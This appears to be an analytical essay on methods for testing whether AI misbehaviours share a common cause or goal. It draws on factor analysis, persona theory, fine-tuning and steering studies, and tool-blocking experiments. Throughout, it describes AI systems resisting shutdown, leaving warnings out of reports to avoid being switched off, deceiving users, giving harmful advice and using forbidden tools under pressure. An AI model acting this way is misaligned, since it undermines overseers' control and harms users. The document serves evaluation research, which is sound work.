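Interventions can distinguish between models that fit the same data. Suppose researchers observe that an agent has not sought extra access in a session. In the network with ω = 0.25, the probability that it withholds information falls from 50 to 31 percent, as it does in the equivalent latent-variable model. If researchers instead prevent the agent from seeking extra access, for example by removing the relevant tools, the probability still falls to 31 percent in the network because the link between the two behaviors is causal, but it stays at 50 percent in the latent-variable model because blocking one effect of a common cause doesn't change the cause.

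In the mutualism model, abilities are unrelated at first and become correlated as they develop. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that a strong general factor in infancy would be a problem for the model. Similarly, evaluators could train many copies of a language model with different random seeds and test them all at the same early checkpoint. If seeking access and resisting shutdown were already strongly correlated across copies when the behaviors first appeared, mutual reinforcement would be an unlikely explanation.

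The explanations predict the following:

| Explanation | Correlations during training | Effect of suppressing only shutdown resistance |
|---|---|---|
| One cause inside each system | Appear with the cause | Other behaviors don't change |
| Overlapping components | Appear when tests begin to use the same components | Other behaviors change if the method alters shared components |
| Mutual strengthening | Start near zero and grow | Other behaviors end up weaker if suppression starts early |
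| Direct influence within a session | Appear when one behavior begins to affect another | Other behaviors weaken immediately |

The timing of an intervention matters most for mutualism. In the example with three abilities, holding one ability at zero throughout development would leave the other two at 3.75 instead of 5. If researchers suppressed a behavior only after training, the other behaviors would not change, because the trained weights would stay fixed. The result would look the same as for a common cause.

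Direct influence can't explain correlations between tests that evaluators run in separate fresh sessions, because nothing that happens in one session affects another. In the example battery, direct influence would matter only if evaluators ran several tests in the same session.

The available data on change over time are weak and concern capabilities. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first principal component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 on. He links the drop to models specialized in reasoning. But with only four models in the later group, the drop could easily be due to chance, and he cautions that there are too few data to confirm a second factor. Comparing different models also can't show how correlations develop within one training run.

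### Safety training applied to everything at once

Petrova and Burden concede that developers may apply similar safety training to many behaviors at once. The common cause would then be a developer's decision, not a part of the AI system.

Suppose that before safety training, the rates of shutdown resistance, access seeking and withholding information are unrelated across systems. Each round of safety training then cuts all three rates by a fifth. If the number of rounds has a standard deviation of 2 across developers, and the logarithms of the starting rates have a standard deviation of 0.5, then the logarithms of the final rates correlate as follows:

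1. One round changes the logarithm of a rate by ln 0.8 = −0.223.
2. Differences in the number of rounds therefore add (2 × 0.223)² = 0.20 to the variance of each logarithm and to the covariance of any two.
3. The starting rates add 0.5² = 0.25 to the variance and nothing to the covariance.
4. The correlation is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.25) = 0.44.

Evaluators could test this explanation by comparing each system with a version from before its safety training, if the developer provides one. If the explanation is correct, the three rates in the example would be unrelated in the earlier versions. A general factor already present before safety training would need another explanation.

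Evaluators could also add behaviors that developers were unlikely to have trained against. If safety training works separately on each behavior, the added behaviors shouldn't correlate with the rest. But training on one behavior may change others that nobody trained.

### Characters from the training text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post by researchers at Anthropic, offers an explanation of why the effects of training spread in this way. A language model first learns to predict text, including text by or about many kinds of people, fictional characters and AI systems. To do this, it learns to simulate these characters, or personas. Later training, called post-training, refines one persona, the Assistant, which users talk to.

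*The Persona Selection Model* describes post-training as a process of updating a probability distribution. The model begins with many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, and each training example makes the hypotheses that predicted it more probable. Suppose a model starts with three hypotheses, that the Assistant is careful, careless or malicious, with probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent. If nobody asks for insecure code, these characters write it in 2, 30 and 60 percent of cases respectively. By Bayes' rule, training on insecure code changes the probabilities as follows:

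| Training examples with insecure code | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 35% | 53% | 12% |
| 2 | 3% | 67% | 30% |
| 5 | 0% | 22% | 78% |

After five examples, the model mostly plays a malicious character, which may also give harmful advice or deceive users. This would explain emergent misalignment. If the training prompts had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have written it about equally often, so their probabilities would hardly have changed, which would explain why inoculation prompting works. Real fine-tuning probably doesn't follow Bayes' rule this closely, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't quite support a strict version of this idea.

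Personas can also make the scores of different systems correlate. Suppose a cautious character resists shutdown in 5 percent of trials, seeks extra access in 10 percent and withholds information in 5 percent, while a ruthless character does these things in 50, 60 and 40 percent. A system that plays the ruthless character in 20 percent of sessions would score 14, 20 and 12 percent, and one that plays it in 40 percent would score 23, 30 and 19. If systems differed only in how often they played the ruthless character, their scores would fit one factor perfectly apart from sampling noise. The behaviors would correlate because they occurred together in the people and characters that the training text described.

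### Whether a persona is a goal

A persona can be a common cause of a system's correlated behaviors. Marks and colleagues cite research on GPT-4o that found an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening or weakening this feature changed how often the model misbehaved. But Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant is the same character in every context. Earlier text in a conversation can change which character the model plays, so a persona may be a common cause only within a session.

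Correlated behaviors can share a cause that isn't a goal. *The Persona Selection Model* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by claiming that the United States has 38 states. The choice of a character from that period explains both behaviors, but the model isn't steering toward any outcome. Insecure code is similarly ambiguous, because it fits both a character who wants to cause harm and one who is merely sarcastic.

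Some characters have goals, and a model that simulates them well might pursue those goals flexibly. A model playing an AI system that fears being switched off could have the goal of avoiding shutdown while it played that role, but might not have it in another role.

A goal that a model states is weaker evidence. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. They think post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged this goal, which is familiar from stories about AI takeover.

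Some preferences may extend beyond the Assistant role. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant asking a probability question, and tails meant asking for a program to poison a city's water. Although the model was writing the user's words, it continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Before post-training, the model usually gave both outcomes about the same probability across many versions of this test. The researchers don't think these results settle whether a system's goals belong only to its personas.

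A system could also pursue an outcome that none of its personas wants. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users engaged, and the model learns to switch personas whenever a user seems bored. The system would then steer toward engagement even if no persona cared about it, so understanding the personas would not be enough to predict what the system does.

Evaluators can check whether a persona explains the results better than a goal by also testing for behaviors that wouldn't serve the goal. A ruthless, ambitious character would probably seek access, withhold information, and boast. A goal to keep operating could explain the first two, but it gives a system no reason to boast. So if boasting correlated with the other behaviors, a persona would be the better explanation.

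Existing data slightly favor the persona explanation. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* reports a factor that linked power-seeking with narcissism but did not include self-preservation. Vanity and a desire for power often go together in fictional villains, but vanity doesn't help a system stay in operation. The evidence is limited because some of the prompts and training used to alter the models may have affected several traits at once.

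## Testing for a common cause by changing behavior

Researchers can change an AI system in ways that psychologists can't change a person, such as retraining a copy, removing one tool, or altering the network's activity while it writes. These interventions test the common-cause model more directly than correlations do. If one latent variable produces the scores on all nine tests in the example battery, anything that changes the variable must change every score, and the loadings determine by how much.

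### Proportional shifts

Suppose an intervention changes η by Δη and affects the tests in no other way. In the one-factor model, xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, the average score on test i then changes by λᵢΔη. Dividing the shift on one test by the shift on another cancels Δη:

shift on test i / shift on test j = λᵢ / λⱼ

The ratio is the same for every intervention that acts only through η, however strong it is and whichever way it pushes. Here are the predicted shifts for the four tests with loadings of 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8:

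| Intervention | x₂ | x₃ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers η by 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.45 | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| Raises η by 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Blocks shutdown resistance without changing η | −0.50 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

When η moves, the shift on x₃ is always 1.5 times the shift on x₅. An evaluator can check this without knowing the loadings by checking that the cross products are equal (−0.35 × 0.90 = −0.45 × 0.70). This is the tetrad rule again, with two interventions in place of two of the tests.

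In the last row, evaluators block one behavior and leave η unchanged. Access seeking would then change only in a network model.

One way to test for a goal to keep operating might be to tell the system, in its system prompt, that its operator will restart it after every shutdown. A system with this goal would then have much less reason to resist shutdown, collect permissions or mislead an overseer, so all nine scores should fall in proportion to their loadings. If only the shutdown scores fell, the other behaviors would probably have a different source.

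### A statistical test and its counterpart in genetics

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) turned this prediction into a formal test in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*. They distinguish two claims that researchers often treat as the same. In a basic factor model, one latent variable reproduces the correlations among the items. A structural model also requires that outside causes affect the items only through the latent variable and that the items have no effects of their own.

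If the structural model is right, two groups of people with different values of any other variable Z must differ in their average score on each item in proportion to that item's loading. Z can be a randomized treatment, a later outcome such as death, or something that merely correlates with the latent variable. Confounding doesn't matter, because a confounded association must follow the same pattern.

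VanderWeele and Vansteelandt give two versions of the test, for d items and a Z with p values:

- One version estimates the loadings from the correlations and compares the shifts with them. It needs at least three items and has (d − 1)(p − 1) degrees of freedom. It can reject a true structural model if the items' error terms correlate in ways that the factor model ignores.
- The other version doesn't use the loadings. It checks whether every shift is the product of one number for the item and one number for the value of Z. Two items are enough, but Z needs at least three values, and the test has (d − 1)(p − 2) degrees of freedom.

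With nine tests, an untreated condition and three interventions, the version without loadings would check 8 × 2 = 16 constraints.

They applied both versions to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire whose five items seem to reflect one factor. In an American survey, people who agreed more with four of the items were less likely to die in the next four years, with risk ratios between 0.72 and 0.85. The fifth item, about changing almost nothing if one could live one's life over, had a risk ratio of 0.98. With data on 12,135 people, the version that uses loadings gave a χ² of 57.25 on 4 degrees of freedom. The version without loadings, which combined death and physical activity into a four-valued Z, gave a χ² of 141.73 on 8 degrees of freedom. Both results strongly reject the structural model.

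With a large sample, the test can detect even a trivial departure from proportionality, so the size of the statistic doesn't show how large the departure is. Here the risk ratios show how badly proportionality fails, since one item was unrelated to mortality. A rejection also doesn't show which model is right. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt add that passing the test for many outcomes and treatments would be evidence for a structural model but not proof.

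Geneticists use the same logic. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so a genetic variant is a little like a randomized treatment. In 2019, Andrew Grotzinger and colleagues published genomic structural equation modeling, a method that fits factor models to the genetic correlations between disorders. One of its statistics, Q, tests whether a variant's effects on the disorders are proportional to their loadings. For example, variants of the gene ADH1B affect drinking by changing how the body breaks down alcohol. There is little reason to expect a proportional effect on smoking, so these variants would be poor evidence about a general tendency toward addiction.

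### Why fine-tuning is a blunt intervention

The proportional-shift test assumes that an intervention moves only one cause. Fine-tuning adjusts a very large number of weights at once, so it may move several. Suppose it can strengthen a system's goal to keep operating and also make the system careless. Ignoring a stop request (x₃) loads 0.9 on the goal and 0.2 on carelessness, while leaving a warning out of a report (x₉) loads 0.6 and 0.8:

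| Change in goal | Change in carelessness | Shift on x₃ | Shift on x₉ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The goal is a common cause of both behaviors here, but the ratio varies because the interventions change the two causes in different proportions. The opposite mistake would occur if every fine-tuning run raised carelessness by half as much as the goal. The ratio would then be 1.0 each time, and two causes would look like one.

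Percentages cause another problem, because they can't exceed 100. Take two tests that follow the two-parameter item response model with a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 3, and a system that starts at θ = 0:

| Change in θ | Easier test | Harder test | Ratio of the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 73% | 5% to 12% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 50% to 95% | 5% to 50% | 1.0 |

The ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.0 even though a single cause moves both tests. Comparing changes in log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), avoids this problem. In the two-parameter model, an item's log-odds change by its discrimination times the change in θ, so the ratio between two items' changes stays constant.

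### Broad effects of narrow training

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case in which changing one behavior changed many. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. On prompts unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated wiping out humanity.

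The model misbehaved in separate conversations, so direct influence within a session can't explain the broad misalignment. The insecure code alone can't explain it either, because the misalignment did not appear when the training prompts asked for the same kind of code for a computer security class. The training seems to have changed something that affects many behaviors, and the change seems to have depended on what the code implied about its writer.

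Other narrow tasks have similar effects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on wrong car maintenance advice, its suggestions for getting money quickly included robbing a bank. Fine-tuning on correct answers had no such effect. The researchers also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong information or vulnerable code. After this training, o3-mini sometimes described itself in its reasoning as a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

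These experiments measured misalignment with one number, the percentage of answers that an AI judge considered misaligned. That number can show that the effects of training spread to other behaviors, but not whether those behaviors changed in proportion to one another.

### Eight behaviors in eight models

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses a benchmark called EMERGE. The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code, wrong mathematics and incorrect advice about medicine, law or cars. They then tested the 104 resulting models on 3,202 prompts covering eight behaviors: hallucination, sycophancy, deception, dangerous content, anti-human sentiment, abusive content, discrimination, and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risk.

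The design rules out some simpler explanations. The researchers left out prompts on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice gets no credit for giving more of it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. Two AI judges scored the responses, and the researchers measured each shift as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

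shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The average shift was 0.233 after training on bad answers and −0.023 in the controls, so the shift came from the content of the answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift, 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so part of its shift may be lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B shifted by only 0.001. The fine-tuning method changed the attention component in only 16 of that model's 64 layers, so it may have been too weak to change the model's behavior.

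The researchers also asked the 104 models the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used, and calculated a single misalignment rate for each model. This rate tracked the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but left 40.5 percent of the variance in the eight-behavior profiles unexplained. In 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models, both models had the same rate. The largest difference between the two models on any one behavior was typically 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the researchers tested the same model on different samples of prompts. Models trained on wrong mathematics had a misalignment rate of zero but an average deception shift of 0.31.

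### How many dimensions the shifts have

To find out whether the eight behaviors moved together, the researchers calculated the correlations between their shifts and summarized the eigenvalues with a participation ratio:

effective dimensionality = (sum of eigenvalues)² / sum of squared eigenvalues

For eight behaviors, this measure is 1 if they move together perfectly and 8 if they are unrelated. The researchers got 1.63. The first component explained 77.5 percent of the variance, the second 9.8 percent and the third 4.1 percent. When they shuffled the behavior labels to destroy any real pattern, the measure averaged 7.38, with a 95 percent range of 7.04 to 7.67.

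The comparison with shuffled data shows that the behaviors are related, but not that one factor is enough to explain them. The first component dominates the participation ratio because the formula squares the eigenvalues. If the other seven components had shared the remaining variance equally, the ratio would have been 1.64, almost the same as with a distinct second component.

Deception and CBRN risk fit the common pattern least. Their rank correlations with the average shift were 0.65 and 0.59, compared with 0.74 to 0.92 for the other six behaviors. The second component was mostly deception (loading 0.86), and the third was mostly CBRN risk (0.83).

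The analysis also reveals more about models than about interventions. The researchers subtracted each dataset's average profile before calculating the correlations, to remove differences between datasets. The remaining variation reflects how the eight models differ after the same training. Ministral-3-14B changed a lot on nearly everything and Qwen3.8-27B didn't change much on anything, so a strong first component mostly shows that some models are easier to alter. The proportional-shift test instead requires comparing different interventions on the same model.

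### The ratio test on published results

The shifts averaged over datasets still allow a rough version of the test. The table compares two pairs of behaviors in the seven models that changed noticeably:

| Model | Deception | Hallucination | Ratio | Anti-human | Abusive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.641 | 0.730 | 0.9 | 0.462 | 0.644 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.446 | 0.406 | 1.1 | 0.354 | 0.311 | 1.1 |
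| Qwen3-8B | 0.408 | 0.320 | 1.3 | 0.235 | 0.178 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.587 | 0.200 | 2.9 | 0.241 | 0.173 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.583 | 0.271 | 2.2 | 0.254 | 0.162 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.334 | 0.262 | 1.3 | 0.244 | 0.191 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.425 | 0.001 | 425 | 0.066 | 0.046 | 1.4 |

Anti-human sentiment and abusive content shifted in fairly similar proportions everywhere, as they would if one cause moved both, but deception and hallucination did not. If Gemma-4-31B had shifted in the same proportions as Ministral-3-14B, its hallucination shift would have been about 0.48 instead of 0.001.

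The bounded scale explains only part of this. When I convert the published rates to log-odds, the same comparison predicts that hallucination in Gemma-4-31B would rise from 23 to 47 percent of answers, but it stayed at 23 percent. The averages also cover 13 datasets for deception and 10 for hallucination, because the researchers excluded cases with too few suitable prompts.

A bigger weakness is that each row is a different model. The test requires the same loadings in every row, but deception may not depend on a common cause equally strongly in Gemma and Ministral, so two models could each have a single cause and still show different ratios. Comparing interventions within one model is fairer because the starting weights, the initial rates and, if the common-cause hypothesis is true, the loadings are the same.

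The control models come closer to such a comparison because the researchers trained them from the same eight base models. On average, training on bad answers raised deception by 0.429 and hallucination by 0.254. Training on good answers lowered deception by 0.114. If one common cause moved both traits in the same ratio, hallucination should have fallen by about 0.07. It rose by 0.029 instead, so good answers apparently made the models more honest without making them hallucinate less.

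### What the judges' errors can explain

The results for deception depend on two judges that often disagreed with a human annotator. The annotator labeled a sample of the responses, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.59 and 0.60 for the two judges across the behaviors, but was only 0.44 and 0.36 on deception and 0.30 for both on CBRN risk. These estimates are rough because each rests on about 22 responses and a single annotator.

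Low agreement does not by itself produce unequal ratios. Suppose a judge flags 70 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 30 percent of honest ones. If half the answers are deceptive, kappa is 0.4. A true deception rate r is then measured as 0.3 + 0.4r, so every change in the rate is measured at 40 percent of its true size. The ratio of the change in deception to the change in hallucination shrinks by the same factor for every intervention, so if it was constant before, it stays constant.

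Scoring errors distort the test only when they differ between the systems being compared, for instance if one model's training makes its honest answers sound evasive. The two judges agreed with each other much more (0.80) than either did with the annotator, which suggests that they share some errors that averaging their scores wouldn't remove. A small human-labeled sample from each fine-tuned model would show whether the errors are the same across models.

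### Two kinds of training in one model

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, provide data for a test within one model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then measured how harmful its answers were, how often it preferred harmful options in hypothetical scenarios, and how misaligned it rated itself. All scores run from 0 to 1:

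| Measure | Before | After wrong trivia | After insecure code | Trivia shift / code shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | about 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| Harmful intentions | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 8.0 |
| Self-rated misalignment | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.4 |

If one cause produced all three, the three numbers in the last column would be equal. The intentions score after trivia training is close to its maximum, but using log-odds to adjust for this only narrows the range to between 1.2 and 3.0. The insecure-code model rated itself as quite misaligned but rarely chose a harmful option.

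Vaugrante and colleagues reach a different conclusion. Across 15 versions of three GPT-4.1 models, they found rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 among the three measures, which they take as a sign of one underlying alignment state. A high rank correlation requires only that the measures rank the versions in a similar order, so it can occur even when the shifts are far from proportional.

The ratios are inconclusive too, because models trained on insecure code often answered with code or something irrelevant, which may have affected the three measures differently. The self-rating also averages four question formats that gave different results.

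Vaugrante and colleagues then retrained the models on correct answers. In the trivia models of all three sizes, this reversed about 90 percent of the rise in harmful intentions and 80 percent of the rise in self-rated harmfulness, but only 44 percent of the rise in harmful answers. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since the researchers counted only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt. If 5 percent of a model's responses are harmful, about 40 percent of sets of ten contain at least one harmful response.

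Such a test needs many trials. If a behavior rises from 20 to 30 percent, with 500 trials before and 500 after, the 10-point shift has a standard error of 2.7 points. The ratio of two such shifts has a standard error of nearly 40 percent, too large to distinguish a ratio of 1 from 1.5. With 5,000 trials before and 5,000 after, the ratio's standard error falls to about 12 percent.

### Steering

Steering, a narrower intervention than fine-tuning, changes a model's behavior by adding a direction to its internal activations without changing its weights. To find a direction, OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. One feature became much more active after fine-tuning on incorrect data than after fine-tuning on correct data. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters,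 so OpenAI called it the "misaligned persona" feature.

Changing the strength of the GPT-4o feature mentioned earlier changes how often the model misbehaves. Even the original model gave misaligned answers when the researchers added the feature's direction, which is good evidence that the feature is a cause of misaligned behavior.

The feature isn't the only cause of misalignment. Subtracting its direction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the model trained on bad legal information. If the feature had been the only route from training to misbehavior, subtracting it should have worked about equally well in both. Steering at strengths high enough to cause misalignment also sometimes produced answers that were incoherent or ended abruptly, and OpenAI compares the method to a "blunt instrument".

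Varying the strength of one direction is also a poor way to test whether behaviors change in fixed proportions to one another. Each behavior responds roughly in proportion to small changes in strength, so the ratios between their responses would be nearly constant even if the direction affected nine unrelated mechanisms. An informative test needs directions from different sources, such as one from a model trained on insecure code and one from a model trained to seek permissions. If both act through the same cause, they should change all nine test results in the same proportions. Sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, which can be steered separately as described earlier, are related behaviors that fail such a test.

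Directions from one model can also fail to work in another. In preliminary experiments with fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B, researchers took directions from models trained on profanity or malicious answers and added them to models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. These directions were 57 to 64 percent effective, but directions from the bad-advice models were only 12 to 15 percent effective in the profanity and malicious-answer models. Directions from two separately trained medical models were similar to each other but roughly perpendicular to those from the profanity and malicious-answer models.

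One-way transfer is hard to reconcile with a single cause that every model represents in the same way. But the effectiveness score divides the added misalignment by the misalignment of the model that supplied the direction, which can make transfer look asymmetric. If two directions each add 9 percentage points, and their source models are 15 and 65 points above the baseline, the scores are 60 and 14 percent. Directions at right angles could also influence the same later step in the network, so we can't tell from the angle between them whether they share a cause. Their effects on a varied set of behaviors would be better evidence.

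## Goals that produce no correlation

The common-cause models described so far assume that a stronger goal strengthens every behavior that serves it. But a system that can reach its goal in one way doesn't need another. Two behaviors that serve the same goal can therefore be uncorrelated across systems, or even negatively correlated, and an evaluator who looks only for positive correlations would miss the goal.

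### Different means to the same end

In 1958, the psychologist Fritz Heider described intentional action as equifinal, meaning that the end stays the same while the means vary with the circumstances. For example, someone who wants to get to work takes the bus when the car won't start.

William James made a similar point in 1890 by comparing Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. If someone puts a card between the filings and the magnet, the filings just press against it, but Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet. Romeo and the filings both move straight ahead when nothing is in the way, so only the obstacle shows the difference. This is the main reason many philosophers and psychologists treat pursuing the same end by different means as the mark of a goal. Assuming a single goal also lets us predict responses to new obstacles, whereas an explanation based on habits needs a separate habit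 for each.

*A theory of goal-systems* (Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues, 2002) set out to explain, among other things, substitution, which is the replacement of one means by another. *Variety among Means* (Etkin, 2023) calls all the means to one goal its equifinality set. A goal need not lead to any particular means in that set. According to a later article by Kruglanski, Baldner and colleagues, a goal leads to a given behavior only if it is dominant at that moment and the person selects that behavior as the means.

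### A correlation of −1/3

Suppose evaluators put AI systems in a simulated office where an overseer may switch them off. A system can avoid being switched off by leaving a warning out of its report, so that the overseer sees no reason to act (means A), or by ignoring the stop request (means B). Half of the systems have the goal of continuing to operate, and each of these uses either A or B with equal probability, never both. The other systems use neither.

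1. A and B each appear in 25 percent of systems.
2. If they were unrelated, 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25 percent of systems would show both. None do, so the covariance is −0.0625.
3. The variance of each behavior is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.
4. The correlation is −0.0625 / 0.1875 = −1/3.

One goal causes both behaviors, yet factor analysis finds no general factor. A single factor could fit the two behaviors only with loadings of opposite signs, so it would look like a preference for one behavior over the other. If there are three equally common means and each pair correlates at −0.2, a one-factor model would need a squared loading of (−0.2 × −0.2) / −0.2 = −0.2, but a squared loading cannot be negative.

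The result depends on how often systems use both means. If half of the systems with the goal use A and half use B, the correlation can be almost anything:

| Share of systems with the goal that use both means | Correlation between A and B |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.33 |
| 12.5% | 0 |
| 25% (independent choices) | 0.33 |
| 50% (the rest use neither) | 1 |

The lack of correlation also depends on each system keeping to one means. If each system with the goal instead chose A or B at random in every run, it would use each in about 50 percent of runs, and the systems without the goal would use neither. The rates of A and B would then correlate perfectly across systems.

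In the example battery, each test offers only one of the behaviors, so a system with the goal would have to use that one, and the correlations would be positive. Substitution is therefore most likely to hide a goal in open-ended tests, where a system can choose among several behaviors.

### Blocking one of the means

If the office software sends every warning to the overseer automatically, it blocks A, and the systems that relied on A switch to B. The rate of B then rises from 25 to 50 percent. This rise is evidence for a goal, which the correlations did not provide.

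In the latent-variable models discussed earlier, blocking one effect of a common cause leaves the other effects unchanged, and anything that acts through the cause shifts its effects proportionally. A goal doesn't follow these rules, because if A and B are two means to the same goal, a system's need for B depends on whether A is available.

An evaluator can detect the change with few systems. Of 24 systems, six would switch to B. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all six going the same way would be only 3 percent. The experiment also works on a single system, whereas a correlation across systems requires several.

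Evaluators can block A, raise its price (for example, by requiring twenty extra steps), or satisfy the goal by guaranteeing the outcome. In each case, they record B as well as A. The table compares three hypotheses, each of which starts with A and B at 25 percent. Under the third, systems differ in how far they comply with rules in general:

| Intervention | One goal | Separate dispositions | General compliance factor |
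|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | B rises to 50% | B stays at 25% | B stays at 25%, or falls if the block reminds systems of the rules |
| Raise the price of A | A falls and B rises | A may fall, B stays the same | A may fall, B stays the same |
| Satisfy the goal | Both fall | Both stay the same | Both stay the same |

Blocking one behavior can also raise B because it leaves the agent more steps for everything else. Evaluators should therefore also record behaviors that don't serve the goal, such as reformatting files that nobody asked the agent to change. If those rise as much as B, the extra steps probably explain the increase in B.

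Choosing cases by their results can also mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that if researchers adjust a scenario until misbehavior appears, almost any later change will seem to reduce the misbehavior, because part of the original result was luck. Similarly, systems that evaluators chose because they rarely used B would tend to use it more on a second test, even without a block. Randomly assigning runs to blocked and unblocked conditions avoids this problem.

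### Experiments that block a tool

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have blocked one kind of misbehavior and measured whether others become more common. But researchers have tested whether language models change how they pursue an assigned goal.

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, wrote 830 test questions that agents answer by calling functions from a library of 4,450. Each question has at least two solutions that use different functions. The researchers disabled the first relevant function an agent called, and the error message told the agent to try another. Accuracy fell in all five models:

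| Model | No block | First function blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Accuracy with the block was 55 to 64 percent of accuracy without it, so these models often found another route, but far from always. In 53 to 66 percent of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's searches, so most failures don't look like a lack of interest in the answer. When Qwen had only the three functions it needed, the block did little harm. These models are now old, so the numbers probably understate what current agents can do.

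An evaluator who blocks A and sees no rise in B therefore has to check that the system is able to use B. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, build this check into their measure. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

They estimate a model's abilities by testing each part of a task separately. Suppose a model has to take noisy measurements of some blocks and then build the tallest tower it can from two of them. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring ability would allow 18 cm, and it reaches 17 cm, then its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

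Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most scored below 1 for goal-directedness on some tasks, often because they measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks. In another test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the agent could rebuild it or give up. Models with higher goal-directedness scores generally rebuilt more, except for the Gemini models. This consistency suggests that models differ in how persistently they pursue assigned goals, but an agent that rebuilds a tower is repeating the same action, which could also be a habit.

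*PropensityBench* comes closest to a blocking experiment on misbehavior. Each scenario offers a permitted tool and a forbidden one, and the instructions explain that both would complete the task. The permitted tool always returns an error, while messages increasingly pressure the agent to finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool in 79.0 percent of cases under pressure. An agent that switches to the forbidden tool has changed its means, but there is no condition in which the permitted tool works, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the block.

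One result from *PropensityBench* suggests that models don't choose tools only by what the tools achieve. When the researchers gave forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent, although the tools' functions and the warnings about them stayed the same.

### Experiments that change the outcome

Psychologists often test for a goal by making its outcome worthless. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then paired the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. The rats then pressed less, even in a test where the lever delivered nothing. In a later study, rats with much longer training kept pressing, which suggests the action had become a habit.

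The same logic applies to the experiment by Arghal and colleagues in which an agent sometimes fetched a useless key. In another version, the agent, based on GPT-OSS-20B, could choose between two equally short paths to the target, one of which contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs and reached the target slightly less often than in an identical grid without a key (71.4 versus 75.5 percent). An agent whose only goal was to reach the target would take each path about equally often, unless it happened to favor one side of the grid.

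Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether an unsanctioned action would achieve its intended outcome, using 628,653 samples across 23 models and 11 environments. A system pursuing an outcome should act less often when the action can't bring it about, but this factor had only small effects. By contrast, giving a model an explicit goal, or a goal that conflicted with people's, usually changed its behavior noticeably, and 92 percent of the noticeable effects were in the expected direction.

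The researchers take this as some evidence that outcomes don't strongly drive models' misbehavior, and that prominent features of the story matter more. They say some cues about whether an action would work were subtle, and they don't know whether the models noticed them. Evaluators could ask each model afterward what it expected the action to achieve, though its answer may not be accurate.

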